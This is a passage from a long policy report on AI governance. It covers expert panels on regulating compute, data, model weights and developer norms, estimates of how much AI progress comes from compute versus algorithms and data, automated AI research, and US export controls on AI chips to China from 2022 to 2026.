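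The European panel also disagreed sharply with the American one about voluntary measures. Eighty percent of its respondents said EU policy should not continue to rely on industry self-regulation. One cited the UK, where companies had promised early access to their models for testing but, according to the respondent, had not provided it. However, the two panels were answering different questions. RAND's was looking for measures with some prospect in the United States, and a voluntary standard can be the most feasible option but still be too weak. Only one person from industry answered the European question, so the result may understate support for self-regulation.

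The panel thought that having enough money and staff for enforcement mattered most for keeping EU regulation up to date, ahead of the law's risk-based approach and its technology-neutral definitions. This judgement concerns malleability after a law has passed, which a rating of political feasibility can easily miss.

### How much experts expect mitigation to help

The largest of these studies assessed risks rather than particular policies. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 finished. For each of 24 risks, experts in that area estimated how severe the harm would be over five years, once assuming no new AI-specific measures and again assuming that governments and organisations made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts".

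"Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. On average, the experts expected the second scenario to make such an outcome considerably less likely:

| Risk | No new measures | Pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

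The figure for competitive dynamics, which means companies or states rushing out unsafe systems to get ahead, fell by more than half. Of the risks on this list, it is the closest to developer norms, but the drop cannot be credited to them or to any other single input. Saeri and colleagues kept the description of the second scenario deliberately short, and they accept that different experts may have imagined different policies, such as a safety standard or an international treaty.

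The second scenario also assumes that the efforts happen. If they had an even chance of happening, and there were no benefit otherwise, the expected reduction for dangerous capabilities would be just under 5 percentage points instead of 9.5. Saeri and colleagues did not ask how likely the efforts were, which mitigations would work or how feasible they would be.

The absolute probabilities also call for caution. A cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would count as catastrophic. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than experienced forecasters do, and that people more worried about AI may have been more willing to take part. The comparison between scenarios is probably more reliable than the figures for either one, since a pessimistic expert would tend to raise both. But a risk that starts higher has more room to fall,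 and the study cannot show whether a larger drop reflects this or a belief that the risk is easier to reduce.

The same experts rated how responsible different actors are for addressing each risk. They gave developers of general-purpose models 4 or 5 out of 5 for nearly every risk, and gave the companies that supply computing power, cloud services and data comparatively low ratings. These ratings don't show that developer norms matter more than compute, because MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's website, defines responsibility as a mixture of obligation, capability and causal influence. The supplier category also groups compute with data.

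### Sorting the rated measures by input

The panels' results can be rearranged according to the input that each measure mainly acts on:

| Input | What the experts rated | Result | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | EU regulation of chips, computing power and infrastructure | 58% in favour, 21% against | Ojanen and colleagues |
| Data access | Design and data collection, as a stage for the EU to regulate | 75 points out of 95 for importance, against 77 for compute | Ojanen and colleagues |
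| Model weights | Severe restrictions on larger models, including open-source ones | 48% desirable, 46% unlikely | Ojanen and colleagues |
| Developer norms | Incentives to disclose risks; voluntary standards | Most promising | Romanosky and colleagues |
| Developer norms | Mandatory audits; mandatory standards | Among the least promising | Romanosky and colleagues |
| Developer norms | Continued reliance on self-regulation | 80% against | Ojanen and colleagues |

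RAND's third unpromising category, restrictions on actors, has no row because such a restriction could apply to chips, weights or something else.

These results give only weak support for ranking the inputs. A ranking could put developer norms first, based on RAND's two favourites, followed by compute, data access and model weights. But developer norms hold both the top and bottom places in the RAND results, because audits and standards act on company behaviour whether they are voluntary or compulsory. The measures were separated by how much legal force they involved, which has little to do with the input. If the ranking used the European answer on self-regulation instead of RAND's favourites, developer norms would drop from first place to last.

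Compute's lead over data is just as fragile. Each score is the sum of ratings from 1 to 5 by 19 people, so one respondent raising data collection from 3 to 5 would have created a tie. The panel rated five stages of an AI system's life, from infrastructure to adoption by society, and all five scored between 72 and 77. The item on model weights combines size and openness, so an expert who wanted limits on the largest training runs but free release of smaller models had no good way to answer it.

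Saeri and colleagues suggest a further Delphi study on how effective and tractable particular mitigations are. To compare inputs, its experts would have to rate the effectiveness of changes of a stated size, such as a 10% cut in every frontier developer's training compute, and then judge separately whether any named government could bring them about.

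## How much of AI progress comes from compute, algorithms and data

Experts asked to judge the effect of a 10 percent cut in training compute would first need to know how much compute contributes to what models can do. Researchers have estimated this by comparing models of different sizes from different years and, more recently, by retraining small models with old and new methods. Compute has clearly contributed a great deal, but estimates of how fast algorithms and data are improving differ by a factor of more than 100.

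### Effective compute

A developer can build a better model by using more compute or by getting more out of the same amount. To put both on one scale, researchers ask how much compute an older method would have needed to match the newer model. The ratio between the two amounts is the efficiency gain, and it defines effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one developer trains a model in 2023 with 8 × 10²⁴ operations, and another gets the same test scores in 2025 with 2 × 10²⁴. Efficiency has therefore improved by a factor of 4 in two years, or doubled each year on average. If the second developer then trains a larger model with 2 × 10²⁵ operations, its effective compute is 8 × 10²⁵, ten times that of the 2023 model. Extra compute accounts for a factor of 2.5 and efficiency for a factor of 4. Because the factors multiply,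 researchers usually compare their logarithms, which add up. On that scale, efficiency accounts for 60 percent of the increase.

Real models seldom have matching scores, so researchers also need to know how much a given increase in compute raises the score. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first combined results from 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for each of 179 models. They then assumed that

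$$C = k \log F + b$$

Here C is the capability score, F is the number of training operations, k is how strongly the score responds to compute, and b reflects the quality of the algorithms and data. k was estimated by comparing larger and smaller models within each of three generations of Meta's LLaMA, since models of one generation share a training recipe. The average estimate of k was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given score fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

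The estimated efficiency gain depends heavily on k. If k is low, compute explains little of the rise in scores and efficiency explains more. Using LLaMA 2 alone gives an estimate of 4× a year, while using LLaMA 3.1 gives 20×. With statistical error included, the estimates range from 1× (no gain) to 50×.

### Why the estimates differ so much

Epoch AI's 2026 review, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, collects estimates of this kind, with error ranges that run from about 1.1× to 300× a year. The author's best guess is 10×, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2× and 50×.

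Trends in training efficiency are hard to estimate, largely because data is scarce. Developers often keep their training compute secret, and models outgrow most benchmarks within a few years, so a trend may rest on a handful of models. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, with similar scores and around a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from this pair alone would give an efficiency improvement of more than 200 million-fold a year.

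The statistical models also rely on doubtful assumptions. One influential estimate, of 3× a year, assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given date. If the companies with the most compute also have the best methods, this assumption can badly distort the result. One critic calculated that the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of the estimate. Developers who tune their models to benchmarks also make progress look faster than it is. But most estimates largely miss gains made after pre-training, for which there is little public data.

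### Better algorithms or better data?

The efficiency gain is what remains after researchers account for compute. They have often called it "algorithmic progress", though algorithms may not explain all of it. If efficiency rose 10× a year, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which OpenAI released almost six years earlier. In its review, Epoch AI doubts that algorithms alone could explain such a gain, because the two models are not that different in design.

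Their training data differs much more. Developers used to train on largely raw web pages. They now filter these heavily and add synthetic text written by other models, along with examples aimed at the tasks they want a model to do well. The review attributes most of the efficiency gain to such improvements, though its author is not sure the numbers add up. Some studies that tried to exclude models trained on synthetic text still found very fast progress.

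Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared the effects of newer training recipes and newer text. They took one published recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on combinations of the two, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ operations, moving from the 2019 text to the 2025 text cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, compared with 3.7 for moving from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe.

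Results from such small models probably understate the value of the recipes. Many inventions since 2019 keep very large training runs from breaking down, so they don't help small runs that would have been stable anyway. Carefully selecting text may also matter less for a large model, which has spare capacity for mediocre material.

Even if the result holds at the frontier, it is weaker evidence about data access than it seems. Most of the datasets Patel and Han used were selected from the same archive of the public web, and the later ones are better mainly because their makers had learned what to keep. A rule limiting which material a developer may obtain would not affect that knowledge. A regulator could more plausibly restrict expert-written examples, which Patel and Han did not test. According to Epoch AI's review, the data-related costs of OpenAI and Anthropic are in the billions of dollars.

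### Gains that depend on scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) give a different reason to doubt that new algorithms account for most AI progress. An earlier study had estimated that language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues looked for the inventions responsible by removing modern features from a small model one at a time. Most of these features each saved less than half the compute. Together, all the changes they tested, including replacing the older architecture, made the model 7.9 times as efficient, whereas multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times.

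They then compared two architectures across a range of sizes. One was the Transformer, which underlies today's language models, and the other was the LSTM, which the Transformer began to replace in 2017. To reach a modest level of accuracy, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer. To reach a higher level, it needed 29 times as much. (These figures come from a 2026 revision. The first version, from November 2025, gave 6.3× at 10¹⁵ operations and 26× at 3 × 10¹⁶.)

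The gap grows because each increase in compute reduces the Transformer's prediction error by a larger proportion than the LSTM's. Excluding errors that no model could avoid, the Transformer's error fell in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.093, compared with −0.067 for the LSTM.

Another gain of this sort came from correcting how developers divide compute between model size and the amount of training text. An influential rule from 2020 favoured large models trained on relatively little text. A 2022 study found that developers should increase both in equal proportion. The choice matters little in small training runs but more as runs get larger.

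Extended to 1.3 × 10²² operations, roughly the scale of notable models in 2023, these trends imply a total gain of about 3,360×:

| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352× |
| Rebalancing model size and text | 3.7× |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6× |

Measured logarithmically, the two changes that depend on scale make up 88 percent of the total. In the first version of the paper, extending the trends to 10²³ operations gave a figure of more than 20,000×.

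Researchers invented the Transformer only once, but a method that tracks efficiency by date records a new gain every year, because developers keep training larger models and larger models benefit more from the invention. These yearly gains therefore reflect growth in compute rather than new algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of models that share the same improved Transformer design but use ever more compute. The models' efficiency grows by about 63 percent a year relative to an LSTM but does not grow relative to an ordinary Transformer.

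The 88 percent figure suggests that a limit on compute would have slowed progress more than its direct effect implies, because it would also have held back most of the measured gain from algorithms. The figure should not be read as compute's share of the credit, since the same chips would have achieved far less without the Transformer.

The 2023 figure is an extrapolation more than 100,000 times beyond the experiments, in which the largest Transformer had 29 million parameters and the LSTM runs stayed below 10¹⁷ operations. If the difference between the two slopes were 25 percent smaller or larger, the total gain could be anything from 485× to 35,860×. More careful tuning of large LSTMs might also narrow the gap with Transformers. The calculated gain from rebalancing assumes that developers followed the old rule, which is unclear for many models. The two changes still account for most of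 the gain across this range of slopes, so the importance of scale is better supported than the size of the total gain.

This result is compatible with Patel and Han's. Their oldest recipe was GPT-2's, which was already a Transformer, so their comparison leaves out the largest gain that Gundlach and colleagues found. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data, and they measured how well models predict text, whereas Patel and Han measured benchmark scores, which depend more on choosing relevant training data.

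### The frontier and a fixed ability

Falling training costs help small developers without ending the lead of the largest ones, as Sastry and colleagues argued. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, by Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), describes this as an access effect, which lets more people reach an existing ability, and a performance effect, which lets those who invest most reach new abilities first.

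At the frontier, compute has probably mattered most. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) separates the effects of compute, improvements shared across the industry, and each company's own methods on benchmark scores. Training compute for the top models rose nearly 5,000-fold. Shared improvements were equivalent to about a 7.5-fold increase in compute, and the gain from companies' own methods was also far smaller than the growth in compute.

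Below the frontier, the same study finds a different pattern. It compares the first model to score at least 15 percent on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, with the smallest models that later passed that mark. The small models used less compute but scored slightly higher, at 18.0 percent against 16.6. Shared progress and company methods explained much more of the result here.

The cost of training a model to a given level of ability can fall greatly. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) cites an estimate that the computing for GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and by 2026 a model called nanochat, trained for $73, matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) suggests that this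 600-fold fall might combine 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from learning algorithms, 2.5× from engineering and 8× from better data. This split is a guess, though the 600-fold total comes from two actual training runs.

How quickly compute stops being a barrier to a dangerous ability therefore depends on how fast training becomes more efficient, which is disputed. Suppose that an ability first appears in a model trained with 10²⁶ operations for $100 million. If efficiency improves 10× a year, a developer can reproduce the ability three years later with 10²³ operations, which would cost $100,000 even if chip prices stayed the same. If efficiency improves 2× a year, it would still cost $12.5 million. A criminal group could probably afford $100,000 but not $12.5 million.

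The evidence on scale makes the slower rate more plausible for small developers, because an invention that helps only in large training runs does little for a developer who cannot afford one. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) estimates the difference using the first version of the paper by Gundlach and colleagues. Efficiency rose 21,400-fold with compute growing as it did, but only 155-fold with compute fixed at 10¹⁸ operations. At fixed compute, the compute needed for a given result therefore halved about every 13 months instead of every 7. Most of the 155-fold gain came from the switch to the Transformer. Forethought concludes that a cap on the size of training runs would work better than earlier estimates implied, with less need to restrict research as well.

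Patel and Han found an even slower rate in their small models, 1.57× a year for data and recipes together. Neither figure covers reasoning training or distillation from a stronger model, and both of these methods can greatly reduce the compute needed to reproduce an ability. The cap would last longer than if the rate were 10× a year, but it would still lose its effect over time.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* reports that 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more compute than GPT-3 by 2024. A government that wants to control everyone who can reach a fixed level of ability must supervise a growing number of ever smaller developers, and might one day have to supervise individuals. Rules aimed at the current leading developers remain more practical, and they give governments some warning of new dangers.

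### When compute does the work of researchers

People used to do nearly all the work of finding better algorithms. AI agents now do part of it, and since they run on chips, a company can turn compute into research labour by running more of them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* represents the supply of automated researchers as

$$N = K C^{\gamma}$$

where K is the compute used to run them, C is their capability, and γ sets how much capability counts relative to numbers. The paper could find almost no public data on K. One exception is OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

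If the agents find improvements that make the next agents better researchers, progress could keep accelerating without more chips or staff. The paper estimates that this would happen only if each one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of benchmark performance, raised research productivity by at least 15 percent. Since coding agents appeared, the actual figure has been around 9 percent, though it seems to be increasing.

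That threshold is based on efficiency growing 3× a year. If it grew 10× a year, the figure in Epoch AI's review, and everything else stayed the same, the threshold would drop to about 7 percent and the feedback would already be strong enough. But if much of the measured progress came from larger training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues argue, the higher figure includes gains that researchers could not have produced on a fixed stock of chips. The dispute over efficiency therefore affects estimates of whether AI progress could run away.

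*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reaches a similar conclusion using a different method. In its model, sustained acceleration requires AI both to take over more research tasks and to do each task with less compute. Both conditions held in 49 percent of simulations. The result depended more on the rate of efficiency progress than on all the other inputs combined. Acceleration occurred in none of the simulations where that rate was in its slowest fifth, compared with 85 percent of those where it was in its fastest fifth. The 49 percent reflects ranges chosen to cover the published evidence, so it is not a forecast, and the model leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments. Data could be another constraint, although Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that a shortage would only slow the acceleration.

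Automated research makes compute matter more to the risk of losing control of AI. A company short of chips could once make up some of the difference by hiring talented researchers, but if its researchers also run on chips, it will be short of both. A cap on a company's total stock of chips would limit how many automated researchers it could run, whereas a cap on the size of each training run would leave it free to run thousands of them on its remaining chips. Any efficiency gains these researchers find would also, once they spread, let small groups obtain existing AI capabilities sooner. Limits on compute could therefore become more important for controlling the leading companies but less useful against criminals.

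### From capability to risk

Even if compute accounted for 80 percent of the rise in benchmark scores, it would not necessarily account for 80 percent of any risk. The studies that divide up AI progress leave out developer norms, which may add nothing to a model's score but still affect risk. For example, if two companies train identical models and only one publishes the weights, the risk of misuse differs greatly.

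Thresholds can also make an input's share of general progress a misleading measure of its effect on risk. Even if compute produced most of a model's improvement, better data might supply the last small gain that made the model useful to a novice weapon-maker. Data's share of general progress would then greatly understate its effect on this risk.

Benchmarks also average over many tasks, nearly all of them harmless. Patel and Han expect that tests of coding or problem-solving would have favoured quite different training material from the general questions they used, and the same is probably true of tests of dangerous skills. A few thousand specialised documents could barely change a model's average score and still determine how much it knows about growing a pathogen.

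## US export controls on AI chips, 2022 to 2026

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. These controls are the largest attempt so far by one government to limit another country's compute, so they are the best available test of how far policy can change compute, which analysts had rated the easiest input to govern.

### The rules of 2022 and 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which American technology needs an export licence. It issued its first rule on AI chips on 7 October 2022. A second BIS rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), describes the first as covering advanced chips, computers and semiconductor manufacturing. BIS also claims authority over chips made abroad with American technology, including the Nvidia chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan.

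The 2022 rule defined a restricted chip partly by how fast it could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia then designed chips for the Chinese market with slower connections but similar processing power. In October 2023 BIS replaced the connection-speed criterion with performance density, roughly a chip's processing power relative to its area. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, a legal analysis, BIS also extended its licensing requirements to 43 countries to stop buyers from routing chips through third countries. Sellers needed a licence to supply any company headquartered in China, even if it took delivery elsewhere.

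The 2023 licence requirement for overseas branches of Chinese companies later caused confusion. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips that also covered some model weights, and in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, notes that the Commerce Department did not say whether the overseas branches still needed licences (FDD, 2026). Orders from Southeast Asia, where many of these branches are, surged over the following year, though it is unclear how many of the chips went to them. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not issue guidance on the question until 31 May 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* explains that, according to the guidance, the 2023 requirement had been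 in force all along. Companies that had bought chips without a licence could keep using them until further notice.

### Approval without delivery

In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a chip one generation behind its Blackwell models, in return for 25 percent of the revenue. According to FDD, the H200 is far better than any Chinese chip and six times as powerful as the other American chips that can be sold there. The revenue share may be vulnerable in court. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* points out that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and that a statute stops BIS from charging for licences.

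The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) turned the decision into a rule on 15 January. BIS had presumed it would deny such applications, but it would now review them case by case if the chip's total processing performance (TPP) was below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth was below 6,500 gigabytes per second. TPP is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform each second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An H200 performs about 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16, or 15,832. AMD's MI325X, at 20,919, is just under the TPP limit, and Nvidia's Blackwell B200, at about 36,000, is well over it.

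The rule also requires an independent American laboratory to test samples of each shipment, and the buyer to screen anyone who will use the chips remotely. It caps exports of a chip to China at half the number shipped to customers in the United States. The cap rises with American sales, so a popular chip could go to China in very large numbers.

In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published the licence records. BIS had approved 879,868 chips for Chinese companies across 21 applications between December 2025 and May 2026, out of 3.4 million sought (The Straits Times, *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*; Freedom Bunker, *Revealed*, 2026). Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, all on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, accounted for 272,000 of them. The applications also named two buyers that the committee's chairman, Brian Mast,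 described as fronts for smuggling.

Very few of these chips seem to have arrived. By May about ten Chinese companies had permission to buy H200s but had received none, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. In July a Commerce official told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few. Nvidia has since stopped the shipments. One reason for the delay was that the deals were waiting for clearance from Chinese regulators, Forkast reports. The episode is therefore better evidence about the durability of American policy than about China's supply of chips, because Washington gave up much of its restriction within a few weeks and a decision by the Chinese government helped keep the chips out.

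### Renting chips in another country

A Chinese company that cannot buy a chip can rent time on one in a foreign data centre. For years, BIS guidance suggested that this was legal, which would make it substitution rather than smuggling. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips (*BIS Buys a New Toaster*, National Law Review, 2026). In July 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, alleged that the Chinese developer Moonshot had trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia servers in Thailand, partly through distillation from American models. The allegation helped prompt a new rule, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers*.

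The Bureau of Industry and Security published that rule on 19 November 2026, and it took effect the same day. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the supplier knows that the data centre gives certain customers access to more than 12 million TPP in total. The customers in question are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or any of 22 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. Dividing 12 million by the TPP of a chip gives the number that crosses the limit:

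| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

Suppose the operator of a data centre in Finland orders 2,000 H100s and plans to rent 800 of them to a company in Shanghai. Those 800 chips total about 12.7 million TPP, so the chip seller needs a licence. If the company rents only 700, the total is about 11.1 million and this requirement does not apply. The operator cannot avoid the requirement by dividing the work between two buildings, because BIS adds together facilities that share computing resources or workloads.

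In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so BIS expects the seller to obtain the data centre's records of its own customer checks, including who owns each customer. If the data centre refuses to provide them, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller can resolve the doubt. After the sale, a data centre that begins renting more than the limit to such customers must get a licence itself, according to a second National Law Review article (2026). A data centre that was already doing so when the rule took effect has 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one.

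*US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), an analysis by another law firm, WilmerHale, describes an older requirement that can apply below the limit. According to BIS, its 2023 rule already requires a licence when a Chinese company uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. If the Finnish data centre had only 1,000 H100s and rented 600 to the company in Shanghai, the rented chips would total about 9.5 million TPP, but the seller would still need a licence.

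The new rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever their intended use. American-owned buyers are exempt if the supplier reports the shipments every month. A data centre used only to recommend products or content to consumers can qualify for an exemption from the limit on rented computing. That limit also applies when a foreign company trains a model itself for a Chinese customer, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

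The limit is low by the standards of frontier AI. At 40 percent of their maximum speed, 758 H100s would perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations in three months and would need more than ten years for a training run of 10²⁶ operations. A Chinese company could still rent a cluster just under the limit for fine-tuning or small experiments. It could perhaps rent several in unconnected data centres and run separate experiments in each. The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because the chips there have not been exported.

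The rule's weakest point may be its legal authority. BIS used to advise that providing computing power was not an export, because the customer receives no goods, software or technology. It also supported a bill to give it power over remote access, which passed the House but has not become law. WilmerHale therefore doubts that BIS has the authority for every part of the rule. BIS answers, at least for the older requirement, that its 2023 wording covered remote access from the start, an interpretation that surprised many of the companies involved. If a court rejected that interpretation, the government would have to rely on Congress.

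### The bills before Congress

Three bills would put more of the policy into law. None had passed by early December 2026, but all three are likely to. Maggie Eastland reported that month that Senator Tim Scott had given the last approval needed to attach them to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century.

The AI Overwatch Act would bar companies from selling Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and it also covers remote access. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026 (Roll Call, *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*, 2026). During that period, a statutory ban would be more durable than the administration's own rules, because the administration can rewrite its rules, as it did for the H200, but would need Congress to lift the ban early.

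The Chip Security Act deals with detection and would require advanced chips sent abroad to have a mechanism that lets the seller or the government track their location or keep an inventory of them. Nvidia and other companies had called such tracking untested and possibly infeasible. In December, Nvidia said it would require cloud companies outside the United States to install software that can do this tracking.

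The MATCH Act would restrict sales of the machines China needs to make its own chips. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar Backs House Committee's Passage of Export Control Legislation* describes it as a ban on selling the most essential equipment to countries of concern. American officials would first negotiate with allies such as the Netherlands and Japan, then impose the controls on foreign companies if necessary. A late change to the bill would let companies like ASML keep servicing machines already in China, with US permission. Servicing matters because a chip factory can keep producing for years with its existing equipment if someone maintains it.

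Political support for these measures has changed quickly. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House backing, led a successful campaign to remove an earlier chip bill from the defence package. A year later, The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported growing support in both parties, helped by a scandal over Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting its chips to China. Diplomatic concerns can also delay enforcement. Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech* reported that President Trump suggested his commerce secretary might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid harming relations with China.

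### How much compute China has

About 10 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there, compared with 72 percent in the United States. This estimate, from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, is based mainly on customs records. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, which counts who owns the leading chips, estimates that Chinese companies held just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. That is less than any one of the largest American cloud companies held. It also finds that the Chinese share has fallen over time.

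Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the compute in the country, so smuggling would have increased China's supply by roughly half. At that estimate, counting the smuggled chips would raise the 5 percent ownership share to about 7.5 percent. This share excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

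The range is wide because the evidence is indirect, consisting largely of criminal indictments, press reports and discrepancies in trade statistics. In 2024 and 2025, for example, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. BIS can punish companies that have a lot to lose in the United States much more effectively than it can punish shell companies with empty offices. In February 2026, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates*, Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million, the legal maximum, for sending chipmaking equipment to China through South Korea without a licence.

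If every approved H200 and MI325X had been delivered, China would have gained more compute than smugglers are thought to have supplied by the end of 2025. The approvals covered 879,868 chips, each at least as fast as an H100. If 660,000 H100-equivalents are a third of China's compute, its total is about 2 million, and the approved chips would have increased that by more than 40 percent.

China can also get around the controls by making its own chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* reports that domestic companies delivered 1.65 million AI chips. Forkast puts Nvidia's share at only 8 percent, though the 60 and 8 percent figures may refer to different periods. Chinese chips are slower, so counting them overstates how much computing power China can produce. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese supplier, to produce less than 4 percent as much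 AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Without access to foreign memory chips, that could fall to around 1 percent by 2028. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the capacity of the largest American one.

Huawei is improving its chips nonetheless. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes a network Huawei has developed for linking them, with a little under half the bandwidth of Nvidia's. Chipmaking equipment and memory are harder to replace, which helps explain why the MATCH Act concentrates on the equipment.

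### How far Chinese models trail

China's models are much closer to the American frontier than its share of compute would suggest. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) used benchmark scores to compare open-weight models with the best publicly available closed models. On 3 December the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed by about three months. The gap was larger in cybersecurity, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October).

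These lags concern released models. American companies have stronger models they have not released, and a Chinese company could also be holding back its best work. The lag also does not depend only on chips. Raschka found that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind, although Amazon has far more compute than Moonshot. A company's investment in a model and the skill of its researchers evidently matter too.

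Benchmarks also don't measure how many copies of a model a country can run, though its power depends on this. A developer with a tenth of its rival's compute might train a model almost as good but be able to serve far fewer users or run far fewer automated researchers. Having fewer automated researchers could eventually widen the gap in quality too, though the three-month lag is not evidence that this has happened yet.

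### Did the controls work?

The statements and behaviour of Chinese developers are good evidence that the controls made compute scarcer or more expensive. In 2024 Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips rather than a lack of money. Chinese companies would also hardly have sought 3.4 million chips, or paid smugglers and foreign data centres, if domestic chips had met their needs. This is weaker evidence that the shortage held Chinese models back, because American developers complain of compute shortages too.

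Critics reply that three months is a small gap to show for four years of controls. But without the controls, there might have been no gap, or China might have been ahead. Chinese developers were also getting American chips through smuggling and rental, and could learn from American models through distillation. If Kratsios is right about Kimi K3, its performance partly reflects American chips and models. In that case, the small gap would show that the restriction was incomplete (low malleability), and would be weak evidence of what a full restriction would have done.

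A third interpretation is that the controls backfired by giving China a reason to build its own chips and use them efficiently. The controls probably sped up both trends, but other causes make their effect hard to isolate. Chinese chip makers have gained customers that Nvidia lost, but Beijing was pursuing self-sufficiency in semiconductors well before 2022, and it has been pushing data centres to buy domestic chips even when American ones were available. A company short of chips has a strong reason to use them efficiently, but so does any company with a large computing bill, and better methods spread quickly between countries. Huawei's output suggests that China's added chip production still falls far short of the supply it lost.

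The controls' effect on China cannot be measured cleanly, because nobody knows how many chips China would have bought under free trade. The rules also tightened, partly lapsed and tightened again, and buyers stocked up whenever they expected a change. The United States cannot serve as an untreated comparison, because the controls affect American developers too. TSMC can make only so many advanced chips, so some of those that China could not buy probably went to American companies. BIS recognizes this competition for capacity and requires exporters to certify that chips for China will not use up factory capacity needed for American customers. A ban may therefore increase the American supply of chips while reducing China's, and a comparison between the two countries would overstate its effect on China.

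Better data on individual companies would come closer to isolating the effect of compute than four years of national totals do. If the remote-access rule holds, Chinese developers that relied on rented clusters should fall behind those with their own chips over the next year or so. That comparison would still be imperfect, since the companies differ in other ways and had months of warning.

### From a rival's capability to catastrophic risk

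A control that kept China a year behind would reduce the risk that a rival state gains a decisive military advantage over the United States. American export controls mainly target this risk, and it is probably the one that compute affects most. But the control would not necessarily make the world safer, and a government that regards American dominance as the greater danger would see the same effect as harmful.

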